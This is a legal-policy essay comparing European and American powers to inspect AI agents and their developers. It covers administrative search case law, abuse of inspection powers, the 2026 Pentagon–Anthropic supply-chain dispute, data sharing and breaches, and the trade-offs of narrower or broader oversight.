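In Europe, the national authority could arrive unannounced and ask for the last six months of logs. If the hospital refused, it could be fined and have to challenge the inspection in court afterwards, unless national law required a judge's approval first. In America, the hospital would normally be entitled to precompliance review before any penalty, unless it fell within the closely regulated exception. The inspector would probably also need an administrative warrant to read what patients wrote. European patients have their own right to private life under Article 8, and data protection law would limit the inspector to the health information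 needed for the inspection, but neither rule necessarily requires a judge's approval before the inspector reads the conversations.

If the logs didn't explain the advice and its other tests had failed, the European authority could ask for the agent's source code. To examine the model itself, it would probably have to involve the Commission, which can evaluate general-purpose models but would not ordinarily supervise the hospital. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office will delay intervention, and this agent would be a good example of that problem. American law has no comparable rule for AI source code. An American inspector would need a statute that covered the code and a procedure that satisfied the Fourth Amendment, but one agency could handle both the hospital and the developer.

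European and American law differ less on continuous monitoring. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, but authorities see the records only when they request them or visit. American truckers' electronic logs work in much the same way. Remote access doesn't by itself make inspection continuous, because an inspector can read a log from another city and then disconnect.

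A provision in the Commission's July 2026 rules comes closest to providing for a live feed. It covers "real or near real-time information" that developers share through a software connection, and requires the Commission to define the method and duration. It doesn't say that developers must provide such a feed. The Commission would presumably have to base one on Article 91 or 92, and justify it as necessary for checking compliance or evaluating a model. The rules set no maximum duration, so the Commission might try to make a three-month feed effectively permanent by renewing it repeatedly. A developer could then challenge the feed before the Court of Justice as no longer proportionate, but would normally have to keep sending data until the court ruled.

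Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight doesn't give regulators suitable tools to oversee agents and intervene when necessary. Their point about intervention is strong because the hospital's agent could advise hundreds of patients between two inspections. Even with a permanent feed, though, regulators would still need staff able to act on it.

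## How inspection powers are abused and what limits them

When police inspected Joseph Burger's junkyard in 1982, they copied the serial numbers of a wheelchair and a walker and found that both were stolen. The inspection law covered only vehicles and their parts. Inspectors of AI agents would see much more material outside the scope of their inspection, such as employees' private messages, patients' questions and a company's plans for dealing with the government. They could use this material to look for crimes or punish a critic. They could also pass it to another agency, or someone could steal it from them.

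### Inspections that are really criminal searches

Justice William Brennan, dissenting in the junkyard case, thought the wheelchair showed that the police were only looking for evidence of crime. Before they examined any parts, Burger had told them that he had no licence and no police book, which meant he had already broken every rule in the regulatory scheme. Possessing stolen parts was a crime, but the scheme did not forbid it.

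In *New York v. Burger* (1987), Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority that a state may fight car theft with both regulation and criminal law, and that a proper inspection doesn't become illegal because it turns up evidence of a crime. He allowed police officers to carry out the inspections because many states can't afford a specialist agency for every set of rules. He thought it would be absurd to end an inspection when the owner had no police book, since dealers who kept no records would then get a lighter inspection than dealers who did.

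New York's highest court refused to follow this ruling in 1992, relying on the state constitution. It decided two cases together in *People v Scott* (Hancock, 1992). Judge Hancock dealt with a marijuana grower's land, and Judge Vito Titone dealt with George Keta's junkyard in Queens. Officers at the junkyard had checked parts at random, found two stolen ones, and arrested Keta when his police book didn't list them.

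The vote was four to three. Titone wrote that the government always has a substantial interest in fighting crime and that surprise inspections always help, so a test based on those two facts would hardly ever protect anyone. He compared the junkyard law to the writs of assistance, which let colonial customs officers search any building for smuggled goods, because the law let officers choose which yards to visit and how often. Under New York's constitution, inspections must belong to a comprehensive programme unrelated to enforcing the criminal law, and they need either administrative warrants or rules certain enough to replace them.

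The dissenting judges objected that nothing about New York justified a different rule from the one in the rest of the country. The court's decision would apply to any inspections by the state's new AI office, but it doesn't bind federal inspectors or other states.

Federal courts enforce a weaker limit. In *Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that officials' real motives, which usually don't matter under the Fourth Amendment, do matter in administrative searches. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, has applied this limit to inspections that looked like raids. In *Bruce v. Beary* (2007), about 20 armed officers entered a car body shop, lined up the employees and patted them down. The court held that the inspection was unreasonable if the owner's account was true.

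The same court faced a similar case seven years later, in *Berry v. Leslie* (2014). Sheriff's deputies in protective vests went with a state inspector to check barbers' licences at a shop in Orlando and handcuffed the owner. The shop had passed an inspection two days before. Three judges condemned the raid and complained that the court had already said the same thing twice. The full court then set their opinion aside to rehear the case, but never issued an opinion of its own.

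People whose rights are violated by an inspection may still be unable to collect damages. In 2013 investigators from the Texas Medical Board, accompanied by federal drug agents, demanded that a doctor named Joseph Zadeh immediately hand over 16 patients' records. The Fifth Circuit held in *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019) that this violated the Fourth Amendment because he had no chance of precompliance review. But it also held the investigators immune from paying damages because the law hadn't been clear enough at the time.

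### A barrier between inspectors and prosecutors

Judges struggle to determine what an inspector was thinking, so a rule about who may request what from whom is easier to enforce. Under one such rule at the Internal Revenue Service, a tax auditor who finds firm indications of fraud is supposed to stop the audit and refer the case to criminal investigators.

*United States v. Tweel* (1977) shows how officials can evade such a rule. An auditor was examining a man's taxes at the request of the Justice Department's organised crime section. The man's accountant asked whether a "special agent" (an IRS criminal investigator) was involved. The auditor said no, which was true but misleading, and the Fifth Circuit threw out the evidence. Taxpayers rarely win on this ground, because they have to prove that the auditor deceived them. The rule about stopping the audit is also mostly internal guidance,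 which the IRS can rewrite.

Congress could put a stronger barrier between inspectors and prosecutors in an AI inspection law. Suppose an inspector checking a developer's approvals finds that an employee used an agent to trade shares on inside information. The inspector could report this to prosecutors if the statute listed insider trading among the crimes serious enough to refer, but prosecutors would need their own warrant to see more. They could never ask an inspector to look for something, and courts would exclude any evidence they got by asking. A log of all contacts between inspectors and prosecutors would help defendants prove a breach.

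### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how officials may treat an AI company that publicly opposes them, although it was about buying AI rather than inspecting it. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Anthropic let the military use its model Claude for many purposes, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

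On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, and a day later a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

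Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that this was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo, which said the risk had grown partly because the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that the company could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor change a model after deployment, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before it was punished.

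On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result about a parallel designation under a different law, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the majority's view that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both joined the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

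The two rulings partly concern different measures. Lin was also reviewing the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which went far beyond a customer dropping a supplier. But the courts disagree about whether the Pentagon had a real security reason. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why military contractors should have to drop Anthropic even for nonmilitary work.

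Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) predicted in late November that the full court would probably agree to hear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

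### Standing access during a quarrel

Lin had unusually good evidence of retaliation, because the president and the secretary had announced their reasons on social media. Even so, her final ruling came six months after the posts. An agency with standing access to a company could punish it much more quietly by inspecting more often, asking for more logs, or searching them for an embarrassing message, all of which would look like ordinary work.

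A regulator can also use the violations it finds to pressure a company on unrelated matters. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun group alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's AI office, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. But in 2025 an appeals court held that she was immune from damages. An agency that reads a developer's logs every quarter will nearly always know of some violation that it could pursue or overlook.

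If independent inspectors had already confirmed that Anthropic couldn't alter deployed models, the Pentagon might have had more trouble claiming that it could. That is a reason to give inspection access to an agency that doesn't buy AI and has no say in military contracts. But such an agency offers only limited protection if the president can dismiss its head or give it orders.

Random selection is a better safeguard because it also makes retaliation easier to prove. Under the test Lin applied, once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for an official act, the government has to prove it would have acted the same way anyway. The government could easily prove this for a visit on a randomly chosen day, but would have more trouble with an extra visit in the week after the chief executive criticised the president, particularly if the law required inspectors to write down their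 reasons beforehand.

### When findings reach other agencies

Tax records have some of the strongest legal protection of any information the government collects. After President Nixon's White House tried to use them against his enemies, Congress passed a law in 1976 that makes them confidential, with a list of exceptions. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that immigration officials could use one of these exceptions, which covers certain criminal investigations. Immigration officials asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and that August the IRS supplied about 47,000. In November 2025, three months after they received the addresses, a federal judge found that the IRS had broken the 1976 law and halted the sharing.

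An agency inspecting AI agents would hold more revealing material, probably with weaker legal protection. Wheely's lawyers showed that New York's taxi commission passed trip data to other government bodies 42 times. Immigration officers could use logs from the hospital's agent to find out who had asked whether she needed papers to get treatment, and intelligence agencies could use them to find out which foreign researchers were using a model.

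The Constitution provides some protection. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital had tested pregnant patients' urine for cocaine and given positive results to the police, who arrested some of the women. The hospital said it wanted to get them into treatment. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the tests were unconstitutional without the patients' consent, because their immediate purpose was to produce evidence for the police. The police had helped design that policy from the start, so a court might be more lenient if an AI agency collected logs for safety and another agency asked for them two years later.

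A purpose limit has to list who may receive the records, and an exception for "other lawful purposes" would make it nearly useless. Even a strict list depends on officials obeying it, so it is safer to keep people's names from the agency. For example, a company's software could replace patients' names with numbers before an inspector saw the log.

Masking can still leave a patient identifiable. Suppose a patient tells a hospital's AI agent that she is nine weeks pregnant, takes sertraline and is afraid of being deported. Software can remove her name and her fear of deportation, but it has to leave the drug and the stage of pregnancy so the inspector can judge the agent's advice. Anyone with the hospital's appointment list could then probably work out who she is.

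The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* criticises the White House's March 2026 proposals for AI legislation for setting no limits on the government's own searches. It recommends three rules from model legislation on police searches of large databases. Officials would need a judge's approval at each stage as the search narrows towards individuals, could search only for evidence of serious felonies, and would have to delete data from unlawful collection. Approval in stages would suit masked logs, because an inspector could read a patient's conversation with her name masked but would need a judge's approval to learn it.

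### Theft from the inspector's own files

A breach of a regulator's files can weaken inspection itself, because companies become reluctant to hand over information. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main American bank regulators, discovered that hackers had been reading its officials' email since 2023. They reportedly got into about 100 accounts and 150,000 messages, some containing information on banks' financial condition. JPMorgan Chase and BNY, two of the largest banks, responded by sharing less with the regulator electronically.

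Thieves may also profit directly from a regulator's files. In 2016 hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and stole companies' earnings reports before publication. Prosecutors said traders made more than $4 million from them. Advance notice of a new AI model would probably be worth more.

Requiring the agency to delete sessions by a set date limits the damage. If inspectors copied 500 sessions a quarter from each of ten developers, the agency would gain 20,000 sessions a year and hold 200,000 after a decade. If it deleted each session after six months, it would hold about 10,000. Having inspectors read the sessions on the developer's machines and take away only their findings would be safer still. The agency would lose some ability to spot slow changes like the ones at Davis-Besse, but it could keep yearly counts of each kind of violation after deleting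 the sessions.

Insiders can get past these protections because they have permission to read the files. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the IRS, leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people to journalists, and received a five-year prison sentence in 2024. He had searched the database in broad terms to conceal whose records he wanted, so his search for one person didn't stand out in the log.

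Records of officials' searches have limited abuse better when someone checks them. The FBI may search a large store of communications collected for foreign intelligence. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that FBI staff had made more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Government lawyers found many of these by reviewing the records. The FBI then changed its system so that staff had to choose deliberately to search this store, and yearly searches for Americans fell from about 3 million to about 119,000. The fall suggests that many of the earlier searches were careless, though it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones were proper.

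An AI agency could require each inspector to enter a reason before opening a session, and have an outside auditor check a random sample of the reasons. The company should also receive the list of opened sessions after a delay. The company would quickly notice if an inspector had spent a week reading messages about a lawsuit against the government.

### From frontier developers to everyone else

The U.S. Supreme Court refused in *Barlow's* and *Patel* to extend the closely regulated exception to ordinary businesses, but lower courts have continued to do so. Besides the barbershops and day cares, the Institute for Justice lists rulings on recycling centres, seed producers and dealers in precious metals. It also represents an Ohio taxidermist whom officials threatened with jail after he asked a wildlife officer for a warrant.

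AI inspection could spread without a court ruling, because a fixed threshold such as California's 10^26 operations covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If a training run of that size cost $100 million today and the price of computing halved every two years, it would cost about $3 million in ten years, and a university department could then qualify as a frontier developer.

Financial reporting law has already expanded in this way. Since the early 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Officials have never adjusted that threshold for inflation, which would bring it to nearly $80,000 today, so the rule now covers transactions worth much less in real terms. The government has also extended the underlying law's duties to casinos, money transmitters and dealers in jewels.

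A threshold that rises automatically would prevent some of this. An expiry clause, which ends a power on a set date unless Congress renews it, would also prevent some of it, though such clauses have a mixed record. Congress attached one to the law that the National Security Agency used to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, then renewed the law several times while the programme was secret. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection when the law next came up for renewal in 2015. An expiry clause for AI inspections would therefore need to come with published figures on how many companies officials had inspected, how many sessions they had read and how often they had shared those sessions.

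None of these clauses would stop a later Congress from sending inspectors to people who run agents at home. Those people would have to rely on *Camara* and on the courts' reluctance to treat a private home as a regulated business.

### The case for broader powers

All these limits have a drawback, because if inspectors can see very little, the public has to take companies at their word. OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when outside evaluators with deep access began their work in 2026, and nobody outside the company could have learned this from its published reports. Abuse by inspectors is also partly speculative, while the incidents with AI models that year were real, so someone who worries more about an escaped model than about an intrusive official could reasonably accept weaker limits on inspectors.

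A barrier between agencies can also do harm. In August 2001 an FBI criminal investigator asked to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who was about to take part in the September 11 attacks. FBI headquarters refused because of the rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases. The 9/11 Commission found that officials had misunderstood those rules. The list of crimes an inspector may report should therefore be short and clear, with an open-ended exception for threats to life, so that an inspector who sees an AI agent helping someone make a pathogen knows he may report it.

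Companies can also exploit narrow inspection powers. The narrow version of the inspection law doesn't cover agents that work for customers, so a developer could set up a subsidiary, call it a customer, and move its riskiest agents there. Congress could close that gap by treating all companies under the same ownership as one developer, but company lawyers would look for other gaps.

Blackmun's point about the missing police book applies here too. If inspectors may read only the official logs, a developer that keeps poor ones will get the lightest inspection. Brennan's answer in the junkyard case was that failing to keep records is a violation and may give officials grounds for a warrant to search further. That seems the best way to reconcile narrow routine powers with the need to pursue evasion. Getting a warrant needn't take long. In Keta's case, officers left to get one at 5.30 in the afternoon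 and were back with it by 8, though a judge would probably need more time to understand a request to examine a model's weights.
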